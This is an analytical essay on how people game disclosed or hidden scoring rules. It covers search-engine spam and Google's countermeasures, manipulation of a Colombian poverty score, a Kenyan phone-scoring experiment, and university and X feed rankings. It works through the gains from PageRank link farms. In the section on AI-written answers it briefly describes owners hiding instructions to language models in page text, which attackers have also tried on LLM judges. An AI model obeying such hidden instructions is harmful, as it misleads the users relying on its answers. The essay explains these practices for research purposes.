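The first web search engines mostly matched the words in a query with the words on a page. Suppose an engine scores pages by the share of their words that match the query. A 200-word page that uses the word "flights" four times scores 2% for that query. If the owner adds the word 20 more times, the score rises to 24 out of 220, or 11%, and the page becomes harder to read. Owners could keep the page readable by hiding the extra words, for example in white text on a white background. By May 1996, journalists were calling the practice spamdexing.

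In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998), the Stanford students who went on to found Google, reported that numerous companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Metadata, the descriptions that owners write into a page's code for machines to read, had largely failed as a signal because owners abused any text that visitors did not see. In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial search engines returned its own search page among the top ten results for its own name.

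Some bad results had causes other than gaming. Brin and Page blamed much of the problem on the growth of the web, which had far more pages than anyone could look through. They saw a major search engine respond to the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained only a picture and a three-word insult, because a standard matching method favoured very short pages made up of the query and little else. The method had worked on small, controlled collections such as scientific papers but failed on the web, where pages were very different. This failure looks like the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

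The early search companies kept their methods secret. Brin and Page quote Michael Mauldin, chief scientist of the search company Lycos, who wrote that the services "closely guard the details" of their databases. Secrecy did little to prevent keyword stuffing, because anyone could guess that an engine looked for the words people typed, then test the guess by editing a page for a few minutes and waiting for the engine to read it again.

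Search engines corrected some manipulation by no longer rewarding the text that site owners abused. In 2009, Google announced that it ignored the list of keywords in a page's metadata. Google still bans keyword stuffing and hidden text, but it allows menus that show and hide text for the visitor's convenience.

### PageRank and link farms

Brin and Page proposed to judge a page partly by the links that other pages gave it. Owners control their own text, but usually someone else decides whether to link to them. PageRank gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well linked, and divides each page's influence among all the links on it. If there are N pages in total, the PageRank of page A is

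PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. (The 1998 paper prints the first term as 1 − d, without dividing by N, but it also states that the values add up to one, which requires the division.) If a person follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%, a page's PageRank is the probability of finding the person there.

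Once Brin and Page had published the formula, anyone could calculate the benefit of fake links. A page with no incoming links has a base value of 0.15/N. Suppose someone creates 100 such pages, each with a single link to the same target, which has no other incoming links. Each page passes on 0.85 × 0.15/N, or 0.1275/N, so the target's PageRank is

0.15/N + 100 × 0.1275/N = 12.9/N

This is 86 times the base value and almost 13 times the average page's 1/N. Such a group of pages is called a link farm. If the target links only to the 100 pages, they pass part of its PageRank back to it, and its value rises to about 46.5/N, or 310 times the base value. The benefit grows in proportion to the number of pages, and pages cost very little to make.

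Brin and Page thought a variant in which random jumps lead only to one page or a chosen group of pages could make misleading the system "nearly impossible". The 100 farm pages in the example would then have a base value of zero and nothing to pass on. But the variant gives much less protection against someone who obtains a link from a page that already has a high PageRank. If a page with a PageRank of 1,000/N has 50 links, its owner can sell links that each pass on 0.85 × (1,000/N)/50, or 17/N, as much as 133 farm pages would under ordinary PageRank.

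### The toolbar and the trade in links

Building a link farm required only knowledge of the PageRank formula, but a buyer of links also needed to know the PageRank of the page that would carry the link. Buyers could not calculate this without a map of the whole web's links. According to Search Engine Land's *This day in search marketing history*, Google made PageRank public in 2000, when it released the first version of its toolbar for Internet Explorer. The toolbar showed a coarse score for each page, on a scale up to 10.

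Link sellers used the visible PageRank score to charge site owners who wanted to rise quickly in the rankings, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms Toolbar PageRank is No More* recounts. In Search Engine Land's 2016 retrospective *RIP Google PageRank score*, the journalist Danny Sullivan blamed the score for emails that begged for links and for blog comments written only to leave a link. He argued that Google's decision to show PageRank did more harm than PageRank itself. A Google help page also advised site owners to get more high-quality sites to link to them, until Google replaced this with advice to create sites that people would want to use and share. Search Engine Land's *Google Changes Ranking Advice, Says Build Quality Sites Not Links* compares the two wordings.

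One of Google's corrections was the "nofollow" label, which a site owner can attach to a link so that it passes on no ranking credit. If a blog labels every link in its comments, spammers cannot raise their PageRank by posting there. But this also discards the information in honest recommendations, and people who were not gaming anything have to do the labelling. Google's current policy lets sites buy and sell links for advertising as long as they label them this way.

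Google also stopped displaying PageRank scores in its Toolbar. It had last updated the scores in 2013, and in March 2016 it confirmed that it would remove them. *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark* (Schwartz, 2016) dates their disappearance to 15 April. In a statement reproduced in Search Engine Watch's *Google is killing off PageRank from its Toolbar* (2016), John Mueller of Google explained that the score had become less useful as the internet, and Google's understanding of it, had grown more complex. Schwartz reported in *Google has confirmed it is removing Toolbar PageRank* that Google continued to use PageRank internally. Site owners could therefore no longer see each page's score, but they still knew that links mattered.

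The withdrawal is a poor test of whether hiding scores reduces manipulation, because by 2016 the scores that buyers saw were at least two years old and gave them little reliable information. The trade in links also seems to have continued after the scores were removed. Google's current rules still prohibit paying for links, sending people products in exchange for links, exchanging links excessively, and hiding keyword-rich links in widgets that many sites install.

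### Google bombs

Google's early design also used anchor text, the clickable words in a link. Brin and Page associated these words with the page the link pointed to, because they often described that page better than its own text did. Anchor text also allowed the search engine to return images and programs, which it could not read. But strangers could now influence which queries a page ranked for by choosing the words in their links to it.

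In 2001, the blogger Adam Mathes asked other bloggers to link the phrase "talentless hack" to a friend's website. Such pranks became known as Google bombs. In the best-known example, searches for "miserable failure" returned the official biography of George W. Bush. The method worked mainly for unusual phrases, since few other pages competed for them.

On 25 January 2007, Moulton and Carattini announced in *A quick word about Googlebombs* that Google had written an algorithm that detected many of these pranks. Searches for the targeted phrases would now typically return articles and discussions about the pranks. There were fewer than a hundred well-known Googlebombs, and Google had given them low priority, but it acted because more and more people thought the results were Google's own opinion. It chose an algorithm over editing results by hand because an algorithm could cover many languages.

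The correction did little harm to honest sites, since most of the pages that lost their ranking had never sought it. But it did not solve the problem permanently. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that Google had run the algorithm again in December 2008 and that it had not flagged the query "failure". He gave changes in the web's links and in how Google collected pages as possible reasons for such misses.

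### Panda

By 2011, content farms were looking up what people searched for and publishing large numbers of cheap articles to match. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gives eHow as an example. These articles did address the query, so Google needed some way to judge their quality, which neither keywords nor links could easily reveal.

On 24 February 2011, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* announced an update that noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. The update, later known as Panda after the engineer Navneet Panda, began in the United States. It lowered the rank of sites that copied others or added little value, and raised sites with original reporting, research and analysis.

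Google had an unusually good way to check this update, because a week earlier it had released a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda did not use this data, but it addressed 84% of the several dozen sites that people had blocked most often. This figure measures how many of the blocked sites Panda missed, but not how many good sites it demoted, since an update that lowered the rank of every site on the web would have addressed 100% of the blocked ones.

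In April 2011, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to use the blocking data "in some high-confidence situations". The new signals affected about 2% of US queries. The data could no longer provide a fully independent check on the ranking, and anyone who knew about the change had a reason to block a competitor's site. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda typically affected 6–9% of queries in other languages.

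Panda affected whole sites, or whole sections of them, so a good article could drop in the rankings because of other pages on the same site. Many people complained that sites that copied articles now ranked above the originals, and Google asked the public for examples to help it detect the copiers. Some smaller sites with many advertisements lost visibility, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for*. A year later, when another Panda refresh affected 1.6% of queries, The Next Web's *Google rolls out a refresh to its Panda search update* (2012) reported that companies were still complaining of penalties and that some called them anti-competitive. Google also lost revenue from some partners, and Cutts wrote in 2016 that the loss had been large enough for Google to mention on an earnings call.

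Complaints are not enough to estimate how often Panda was wrong, because the owner of a content farm had as much reason to complain as the owner of a good site. Estimating the rate of wrongful demotion would have required people to judge a random sample of demoted sites without knowing that Panda had demoted them.

Google responded to site owners' questions with *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (May 2011), which listed questions that its engineers asked themselves, such as whether a reader would trust the article and whether an expert had written it. Google withheld the ranking signals so that people could not game them. In Cohen and colleagues' model, the scorer's partial releases narrow down the possible rules. Google instead described the quality it wanted and left owners to guess how it measured that quality. An owner who hired an expert in response would improve the site,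 while one who only added an expert's photograph might or might not gain, depending on the secret signals.

### Penguin

In April 2012, Google announced its next large correction, Penguin, which targeted sites that broke existing rules, particularly through keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google expected an ordinary user to notice a change in about 3.1% of queries in English, roughly 3% in German, Chinese and Arabic, and 5% in Polish, one of the more heavily spammed languages. One affected site contained text that software had rewritten into nonsense, with links unrelated to the subject.

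Google again refused to name the signals. It conceded that many affected sites might not look like spam without expert analysis. This made it hard for owners to recognise or dispute a wrongful demotion, although Google provided a form for people who thought Penguin had unfairly affected their site.

Google's figures for an update's reach give the percentage of queries whose results changed noticeably. Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012) quotes Cutts on what made a change noticeable. Replacing the tenth result might not count, while replacing one of the top five was more likely to. The figures don't measure how many sites moved or whether the new results were better.

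| Date | Change | Reach stated by Google |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Detection of Google bombs | Fewer than 100 well-known cases |
| February 2011 | Panda, United States | 11.8% of queries |
| April 2011 | New signals added to Panda | About 2% of US queries |
| August 2011 | Panda, other languages | Typically 6–9% of queries |
| March 2012 | Panda refresh | 1.6% of queries |
| April 2012 | Penguin | About 3.1% of English queries |
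| May 2012 | Penguin refresh | Less than 0.1% of English queries |
| October 2012 | Penguin refresh | 0.3% of English queries |
| May 2013 | Penguin 2.0 | 2.3% of queries |
| October 2013 | Penguin 2.1 | About 1% of queries |
| October 2014 | Penguin 3.0 | Less than 1% of English queries |

The 2012 refreshes of Penguin affected far fewer queries than the original release, but version 2.0 affected almost as many as the original. Spammers may have found new methods in the meantime, or Google may have learned to detect old ones, and the percentages are consistent with both explanations.

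After Penguin demoted a site, an owner who wanted to follow the rules could remove every bad link and still not recover until Google next ran the update. An owner who did this in November 2013 had to wait until October 2014, and one who missed that refresh had to wait almost two more years.

The other problem was that site owners do not control who links to them. If bad links lower a site's rank, a competitor can buy bad links to that site. Google offered a "disavow" tool that let owners ask it to ignore certain links, but honest owners then had to check their incoming links for sabotage.

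On 23 September 2016, Google made Penguin run continuously and ignore bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to. If a competitor buys bad links to a site and Google ignores them, the site keeps its score and the competitor has wasted the money. But ignoring bad links also makes gaming less risky. A spammer whose links Google detects now loses only what they cost, whereas earlier he also risked the ranking his site had earned honestly.

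### An outside measurement

For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff and colleagues spent a year tracking the results of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 product-review queries, so their evidence does not depend on a search company's own figures. Many review sites earn affiliate commissions, which a shop pays when a reader follows a link and buys something. Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages also tended to be more heavily optimised and showed signs of lower text quality.

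Google's updates during the year noticeably reduced affiliate spam, but mostly for a short time. This would be expected if site owners adapted to each correction, though the researchers could not see why owners changed their pages. Product reviews are among the most commercial subjects on the web, so the result may not hold for searches about history or medicine. An affiliate link alone is also not a sign of gaming, because a site that tests products carefully can earn commissions too. The researchers found the border between spam and useful content increasingly blurred.

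### Buying and borrowing a reputation

In March 2024, Google released a spam update and new spam policies, one of which covers expired domains (Google, 2024). When an organisation stops paying for its web address, someone else can buy it, and links to the old site may still point there. Google's examples of abuse include casino pages on a former elementary school site and commercial medical products on a former medical charity site. This abuse is harder to detect than a link farm because people originally made the links for good reasons.

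A spammer can also exploit the reputation of a site that is still active. Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the others on its domain. This is reasonable when one organisation writes all the pages, but it gives outsiders a reason to pay a respected site to host theirs. Google's site reputation policy therefore prohibits third-party content published on a site mainly because of that site's existing ranking signals, such as a page about the "best casinos" on a medical site. Google also prohibits scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether with generative AI or by copying.

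These rules depend on purpose and editorial control, so enforcing them requires judgement. Google considers whether a page's design and quality match the rest of the site, who wrote the page and whether copies appear elsewhere, but treats none as decisive. It would probably allow a newspaper's coupon section if the newspaper clearly took responsibility for it and integrated it with the rest of the site. It would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils that a business magazine had copied from a marketplace and left out of its site's menus. Many legitimate partnerships fall between these two cases, and publishers have to guess how a reviewer will see them.

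When a human reviewer imposes a manual action, the site owner can learn of it through Google's Search Console service and ask for reconsideration. In site reputation cases, the pages may be subject to a manual action for searchers outside the European Economic Area (EEA). For searchers inside it, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the host site and let it rank on its own merits. This removes the advantage the section gained from the host site without a further penalty, much as Penguin did after 2016. Some site owners can also take a dispute to mediation.

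### The 2024 documentation leak

Around 13 March 2024, an automated program at Google copied internal documentation for part of its search system to a public code repository. Google tried to remove the material on 7 May, but an outside service had already saved it. Erfan Azimi, who runs an SEO company, passed it to Rand Fishkin, a well-known figure in the industry, who published an account on 27 May. Two days later, Google confirmed that the documents were authentic but warned against drawing conclusions from them because they might be outdated or lack context.

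The documentation covered 2,596 modules with 14,014 attributes, or named pieces of data that Google's systems can store. Some, such as "goodClicks", "badClicks" and "lastLongestClicks", belonged to NavBoost, a system that uses clicks to adjust rankings. Others appeared to record a site's overall authority, the age of its host and data from the Chrome browser. Google's representatives had denied or played down several of these signals.

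The leak contained neither the source code nor the weights, and it did not indicate which attributes Google still used for ranking. For example, it showed that Google stored the age of a host, but not whether older hosts ranked higher or by how much. It named far more criteria than the published PageRank formula, but nobody could use it to calculate the benefit of satisfying one. It was mainly useful as a list of things to test. Some of its most striking content was already public. Google vice-president Pandu Nayak had testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company that NavBoost had used click data since about 2005.

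The main published analyses interpreted the attributes but did not measure how rankings changed after people acted on the information. An optimisation firm that says it has found a valuable criterion also has a service to sell. Measuring the effect would have been difficult because the files were public for weeks before the industry noticed them, so site owners did not all learn the criteria on a single date. Google had also launched new spam policies and an update in the month of the original leak, and these could have changed rankings too. A convincing test would randomly choose some pages to change in line with one leaked attribute, leave similar pages alone, and track the rankings of both groups. Researchers have come closer to such control in small document-ranking competitions.

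The click signals are also harder to fake than keywords. An owner can add a word to a page in seconds, but to fake clicks has to persuade many strangers to click and stay, or imitate them convincingly. Clicks are still an imperfect proxy, because a misleading title can attract them. A name like "lastLongestClicks" suggests that Google tries to separate visits that ended a search from visits that disappointed the user, though the documentation does not show how Google uses the data.

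### Answers written by AI

Google now answers many searches with text from a language model, in summaries called AI Overviews and a conversational service called AI Mode. Site owners have begun to optimise for these answers as they did for rankings. The practice is often called generative engine optimisation, or GEO, the abbreviation used in Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

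Influencing a written answer that draws on web pages is somewhat different from influencing a ranked list, because the system must find a page and the model must then use what the page says. Older methods such as link buying can help a page get found. To get the model to use its content, the page's owner might publish the same praise of a product on many sites, so that it looks like a general opinion, or hide instructions to the model in the page's text, which attackers have also tried on LLM judges. A company can benefit when an answer recommends it even if nobody visits its site. Users then have less chance to discover that a page is poor, and the search engine may receive fewer clicks that would help it detect this.

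Google responded by widening its definition of spam. An earlier definition covered content that deceived users or manipulated Google's systems "in order to rank highly". The current one also covers attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land (2026) dates the clarification to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules instead of adding new ones. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get themselves or their brands into generated answers.

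Some existing rules carry over easily, such as the one against hidden text, which covers white text on a white background whether its author wrote it for a ranking formula or a language model. Other cases are harder to classify. A manufacturer that publishes a clear comparison of its products with its rivals' makes the facts easier for people and models to use, but may also be trying to get models to repeat a flattering conclusion. Whether this is prohibited manipulation depends largely on whether the page is accurate and useful.

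A deeper difference from the PageRank period is that nobody writes down a language model's preferences among sources, because the model acquires them in training. Google's engineers wrote the PageRank formula and could work out exactly what a link farm would gain. Now Google can publish rules about what site owners may do, but it has to test the system to find out what gets a page into an answer, much as an outsider does. Google can run many more tests and see the results for all users, but an outsider needs to find only one method that works.

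### No comparison group

This history cannot isolate the effect of disclosure, because there is no comparable web on which Google kept PageRank scores secret. PageRank's formula became public in 1998 and its values in 2000, while the web was rapidly becoming commercial. Brin and Page report that the share of web servers on .com domains grew from 1.5% in 1993 to over 60% in 1997. Trade in links might have flourished even without the toolbar, since site owners could see that well-linked sites ranked high.

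The effects of Google's corrections are also hard to measure. Google applied its Panda update to all US searches within about a day, while it was changing other parts of its ranking. Its figures for the share of searches affected come from its own evaluations, which outsiders cannot repeat without the old and new rankings for the same queries. Nobody can count the successful gaming either, because a page that games the ranking unnoticed looks like any other high-ranking page.

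The site reputation policy offers researchers a better opportunity. The same page can now be subject to a manual action for searchers outside the EEA and rank on its own merits, without the host site's reputation, for searchers inside it. Google states that the manual action does not affect the page's ranking in the EEA. Researchers could track such pages in both regions, use similar unaffected pages to account for other regional differences, and estimate the penalty's effect beyond that of losing the host site's reputation. This would compare two corrections but would not test secrecy against disclosure, because publishers in both regions can read the same policy.

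Google prohibits automated queries without its permission, including those that check rankings. The ban makes it harder for spammers to probe the system, but it also hinders researchers who want to measure how much spam gets through.

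## What people and institutions did when a scoring rule was revealed to them

Two studies of people who learned a scoring rule offer a better comparison than the history of web search. In Colombia, local officials received the formula for a poverty score after the government had begun to use it, so researchers could compare scores from before and after the disclosure. In Kenya, researchers disclosed a rule to a randomly chosen group of participants.

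### The Colombian poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a score to decide which households were poor enough for subsidised health care and other benefits. Local governments organised interviews with households about their housing, schooling and possessions, and a formula turned the answers into a number between 0 and 100. Households below a fixed threshold qualified.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied how many households had each score. Living conditions vary gradually, so about as many households should fall just below the threshold as just above it. If there were 1,000 on each side and someone changed the answers of 300 households above the threshold so that they qualified, the counts would become 1,300 below and 700 above. A jump exactly at the threshold is very unlikely without manipulation, so researchers can detect manipulation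 without knowing which records are false.

The density of scores was smooth at the threshold at first, but a sharp jump appeared at about the time local officials received the formula. Camacho and Conover attribute the jump more to corrupt behaviour by officials than to households misleading interviewers. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were close, and smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers. Some politicians had timed the interviews around elections before they had the formula. Once they had it, officials could work out which answers would put a particular household just under the threshold.

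According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The jump in scores at the threshold doesn't capture cheating if an official gave a household a far lower score than it needed to qualify.

The timing is strong evidence that officials used the formula, but Camacho and Conover had no randomly chosen municipalities where officials never received it. If the benefits became more valuable in the same years, officials would have had more reason to cheat even without the formula, though they would not have known from that alone which answers to change.

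Households can also react to a criterion that nobody has announced, if a question suggests that it might count. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study by Banerjee and others in which a census included a new question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people reported 16% fewer of them, apparently to seem less wealthy.

### The Kenyan phone experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran their experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in Nairobi. They modelled it on digital credit, in which lenders use an app to track how a person uses their phone and base the size of the loan on that. In 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. These lenders already had trouble with gaming. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one man used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then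 took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

The researchers' app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as how many calls a person made and how often they charged the battery. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to traits it predicted from their phone use. In the last stage of the study, a participant could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) in a week if the app predicted that they had a high income. Other offers were based on predicted intelligence, marital status, technical skill and measures of social activity.

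The researchers randomly varied the trait, the rule that predicted it, and whether the participant could see that rule. People in the opaque group knew only the trait and the possible reward, while those in the transparent group also saw the formula in plain words. One version paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Someone who sent 50 texts, had 20 evening texts and made 40 calls would get 213 shillings (200 − 5 − 2 + 20). The app also had sliders that showed people what they would earn for different numbers of texts and calls.

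Participants had to accept each week's offer before seeing its terms, so the terms could not affect who accepted. Nobody who had seen the rule for a trait later received an opaque offer for that trait. People in the opaque group could not tell which rule would determine their pay, so the researchers could use each person's behaviour to evaluate both rules.

### What it costs to fake a behaviour

Earlier in the study, the researchers had measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks the app paid the same amount whatever people did. In others it offered a randomly chosen rate for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person

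½ × c × d²

so each extra action costs more than the last. A person who earns β for each action will continue until the next one costs as much as it pays, which happens at d = β/c. If people respond strongly to a small payment, c must be low.

The table gives the estimated costs of several behaviours, what those costs imply for a typical person who earns one US cent (about one shilling) per action, and the weights in the two rules for income.

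| Behaviour | Cost c | Extra actions a week for 1¢ each | Standard weight (¢) | Robust weight (¢) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Different people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

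Texts are cheap to send, and calls are harder to receive than to make because someone else has to dial. People barely changed more complex features, such as their average call length, when paid to do so. Average battery level was among the best predictors of income or intelligence and also one of the easier features to fake. Individual estimates were often imprecise. In a simpler analysis, paying an extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more, with a standard error of 16.

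People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than others. When the researchers included differences they could not explain, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### A rule that expects gaming

The standard rule used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. The researchers tuned it to keep at most three features. With a single behaviour x and a desired payment y, it chooses a base payment α and a weight β to minimise the average of

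(y − α − βx)²

plus a penalty for large weights. This assumes that people will go on using their phones as they did when nobody paid them to change. The robust rule replaces x with the behaviour expected once the rule is in force:

(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²

where γ is a person's gaming ability. When the scorer considers a higher weight, the calculation now includes the extra gaming that this weight would cause.

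Gaming is hard to correct for because people game by different amounts, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. Suppose a rule pays 1¢ per text, and half the participants respond by sending 20 extra texts while the others send 40. The scorer can subtract the average of 30, but payments are still 10¢ too high or too low because the scorer cannot tell the two groups apart. If the rule pays only half a cent per text, the groups send 10 and 20 extra texts, and after the scorer subtracts 15, payments are wrong by only 2.5¢. Halving the weight reduces the error from gaming by three quarters, but it also makes less use of honest differences between participants.

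This is why the robust rule puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake. For income, the weight on texts sent fell by 73%, while the weight on calls made fell by only 13%. The rule also replaced texts received with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate. But if the people whom the scorer wants to pay more also find a behaviour easier to fake, faking it helps identify them, and the method may increase the weight on that behaviour.

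### What disclosure changed

The researchers set a desired payment for each person. For a yes-or-no trait, it was 1,000 shillings for people with the trait and nothing for the rest. For a trait such as income, it rose in proportion to the trait, up to 1,000 shillings. They then calculated the root mean squared error, a typical gap between actual and desired payments that gives large gaps extra weight. The averages over all traits were:

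| Rule | Secret | Disclosed | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was $0.51 lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). Björkegren and colleagues emphasise another comparison, in which a scorer replaces a secret standard rule with a public robust one. This raises the error from $3.78 to $4.13, an increase of 9.3% with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

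When participants saw the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when they did not. People who were offered money for seeming rich but had not seen the rule tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. These particular changes could have been due to chance.

Wrong guesses also cause the harm in Ghalme and colleagues' model, but in Kenya both rules made smaller errors when they were kept secret, so the price of opacity was negative for both. The difference probably comes from how the rules rewarded people. In the model, an applicant who stops just short of a secret cut-off loses the whole reward, while a participant in Kenya who misjudged the value of a call lost a few cents.

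Earlier versions of the paper gave different figures for the loss from disclosure. The 2020 version put it at 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the robust one, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) put it at 17% and 6%. The latest results are less favourable to disclosure than those of 2023. The wording of the 2023 version suggests that the 6% compared the robust rule with its own secret version, in which case the matching figure is now 11%, not 9.3%. The change may be partly because the 2023 version's main analysis left out some weeks with server failures or a calculation mistake, while the later one includes every week with usable data. The latest online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), has the same payment errors as the 2025 text.

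### How far to trust the Kenyan estimates

The results behind these averages varied widely between traits. For income, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by less than 4%, and the robust rule's advantage under disclosure could easily have been chance (p = 0.495). The researchers chose traits for which the standard and robust rules differed, which they acknowledge tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation. The 23% figure is therefore not an estimate for a typical scoring rule.

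Phone use predicted some of the traits poorly. It explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, which reduces the typical error by about 1.5% compared with paying everyone the same amount. Most of the error in such cases is unrelated to gaming, so the same amount of gaming would increase a more accurate rule's error by a larger percentage.

A further check weakens the evidence on disclosure more seriously. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis without participants who had earlier been paid for the same behaviours that later appeared in a prediction rule. The standard rule's error was then $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, and the robust rule's was $4.41 when secret and $4.11 when disclosed. The harm from disclosure is no longer visible, though the secret figures are too imprecise to show that disclosure helped. The check removed only 14% of the observations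 under secrecy but raised the standard rule's secret error by more than a third, so a few small groups may have had a lot of influence on the averages. The robust rule still had a lower error than the standard rule under disclosure.

The behavioural model was better at choosing a rule than at predicting how much damage gaming would do. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that people would manipulate heavily, and that scorers may not need precise cost estimates.

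Simpler methods may then do nearly as well. In simulations for income, a standard rule limited to the half of the features that were harder to fake had an expected error of $3.60 when disclosed, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for an unrestricted standard rule. For intelligence, the restriction did not help. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs, but a rule based on them achieved about four fifths of the simulated gain for income and none for intelligence.

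Repeated retraining on people's latest behaviour was less dependable. In the simulations, it performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, the retrained rule eventually performed worse than one that was never retrained. Frankel and Kartik's argument for commitment implies that retraining will fall short of the best rule, but not necessarily that it will get worse with more rounds.

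### Learning a hidden rule from its winners

The opaque group in Kenya had little chance to learn, because people could not see what others had done to earn more. But authors who compete for search rankings can read the pages that beat theirs. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, reproduced this situation in a competition among students, who wrote documents for particular search queries and tried to get them ranked first. The students did not know the ranking function, but after each round they could see the ranking and the competing documents, then revise their own.

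Over successive rounds, the students made their documents more like the previous winners. The researchers' game-theoretic analysis supports this as a sensible strategy for an author who does not know the ranking function. The researchers could also predict quite accurately which documents would rise to first place. They did this without the ranking function, using a few measures of how the documents had changed relative to earlier winners.

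An author who copies a winning document does not need to know which of its features mattered. But copying is not always gaming, because if the winner answered the query well, an imitator may improve by covering the same points. Even then, readers may end up with several nearly identical documents where they previously had different ones to choose from.

Language models can now do this revision. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Kurland and Tennenholtz from the original study, prompted a model to revise documents for higher rankings and entered it in such competitions. It raised the documents' ranks while staying largely faithful to their original content. Fidelity rules out the crude form of gaming in which an author invents content that seems likely to rank well, but it does not establish that the revised document is more useful. The main practical change is speed,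 since a model can study the winning documents and rewrite a page in seconds.

### University rankings and X's feed

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks American universities on indicators such as graduation rates and class sizes, and it publishes the weights. Northeastern University in Boston openly worked to raise its position, partly by offering more classes with 19 students, the largest size that received full credit. Students in those classes may well have benefited. Other universities reported false figures. In 2021, a jury convicted a former dean of Temple University's business school of fraud over data sent to *U.S. News*. In 2022, Columbia University conceded that some of its figures were wrong after one of its mathematics professors challenged them, though this does not show that the errors were deliberate.

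The evidence is weaker for the part of the ranking that relies on universities' opinions of one another. In 2009, a researcher at Clemson University alleged that its leaders had given competing institutions low marks in the reputation survey. The university disputed this.

Twitter, now X, published much of its feed-ranking code in March 2023. The accompanying notes listed the weights that multiplied the predicted probability of each reaction to a post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the author then engaged with 75. The company did not release the trained model that made these predictions, so outsiders who knew the weights still could not calculate how to get a reply.

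Marketers quickly advised people to provoke replies and answer them. It is much less certain that publishing the weights increased this behaviour, because a few months later the company began to share advertising revenue with some users, based on advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. Anyone in the scheme then had a direct financial reason to seek replies, whether or not they had heard of the weights. Some claim that groups used the published penalties for blocks and reports to suppress opponents, but people organised such campaigns before the release too, so it may not have caused them.

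### Separating disclosure from higher stakes

Only the Kenyan experiment varied disclosure while holding the reward fixed. Both groups could earn up to 1,000 shillings in the same weeks, so a higher prize cannot explain why people who saw the rule followed it more closely. The experiment disclosed the rule in a very helpful form, with a short formula and a calculator, and a long technical document might have had less effect. The researchers also could not stop participants from telling one another about the rules, which would have made the two groups more alike.

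The Colombian data cannot separate the effect of the release from that of other events around that time, but the location of the jump partly makes up for this. Scores crowded just below one number, as one would expect if people could calculate them, whereas a general rise in cheating might have lowered scores across a wide range. No comparable pattern identifies the effect of X's release, because the revenue scheme also encouraged the reactions with high weights. With university rankings, the published weights and the value of a high position have influenced behaviour together for decades, so their effects are also hard to separate.

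The ranking competitions controlled the stakes but hid the ranking function from every author. Their results therefore show how much people can learn without disclosure, but can't show how much more disclosure would have helped them. A researcher could measure that by giving the function to half the authors and comparing the two groups on both their ranks and independent ratings of their documents.

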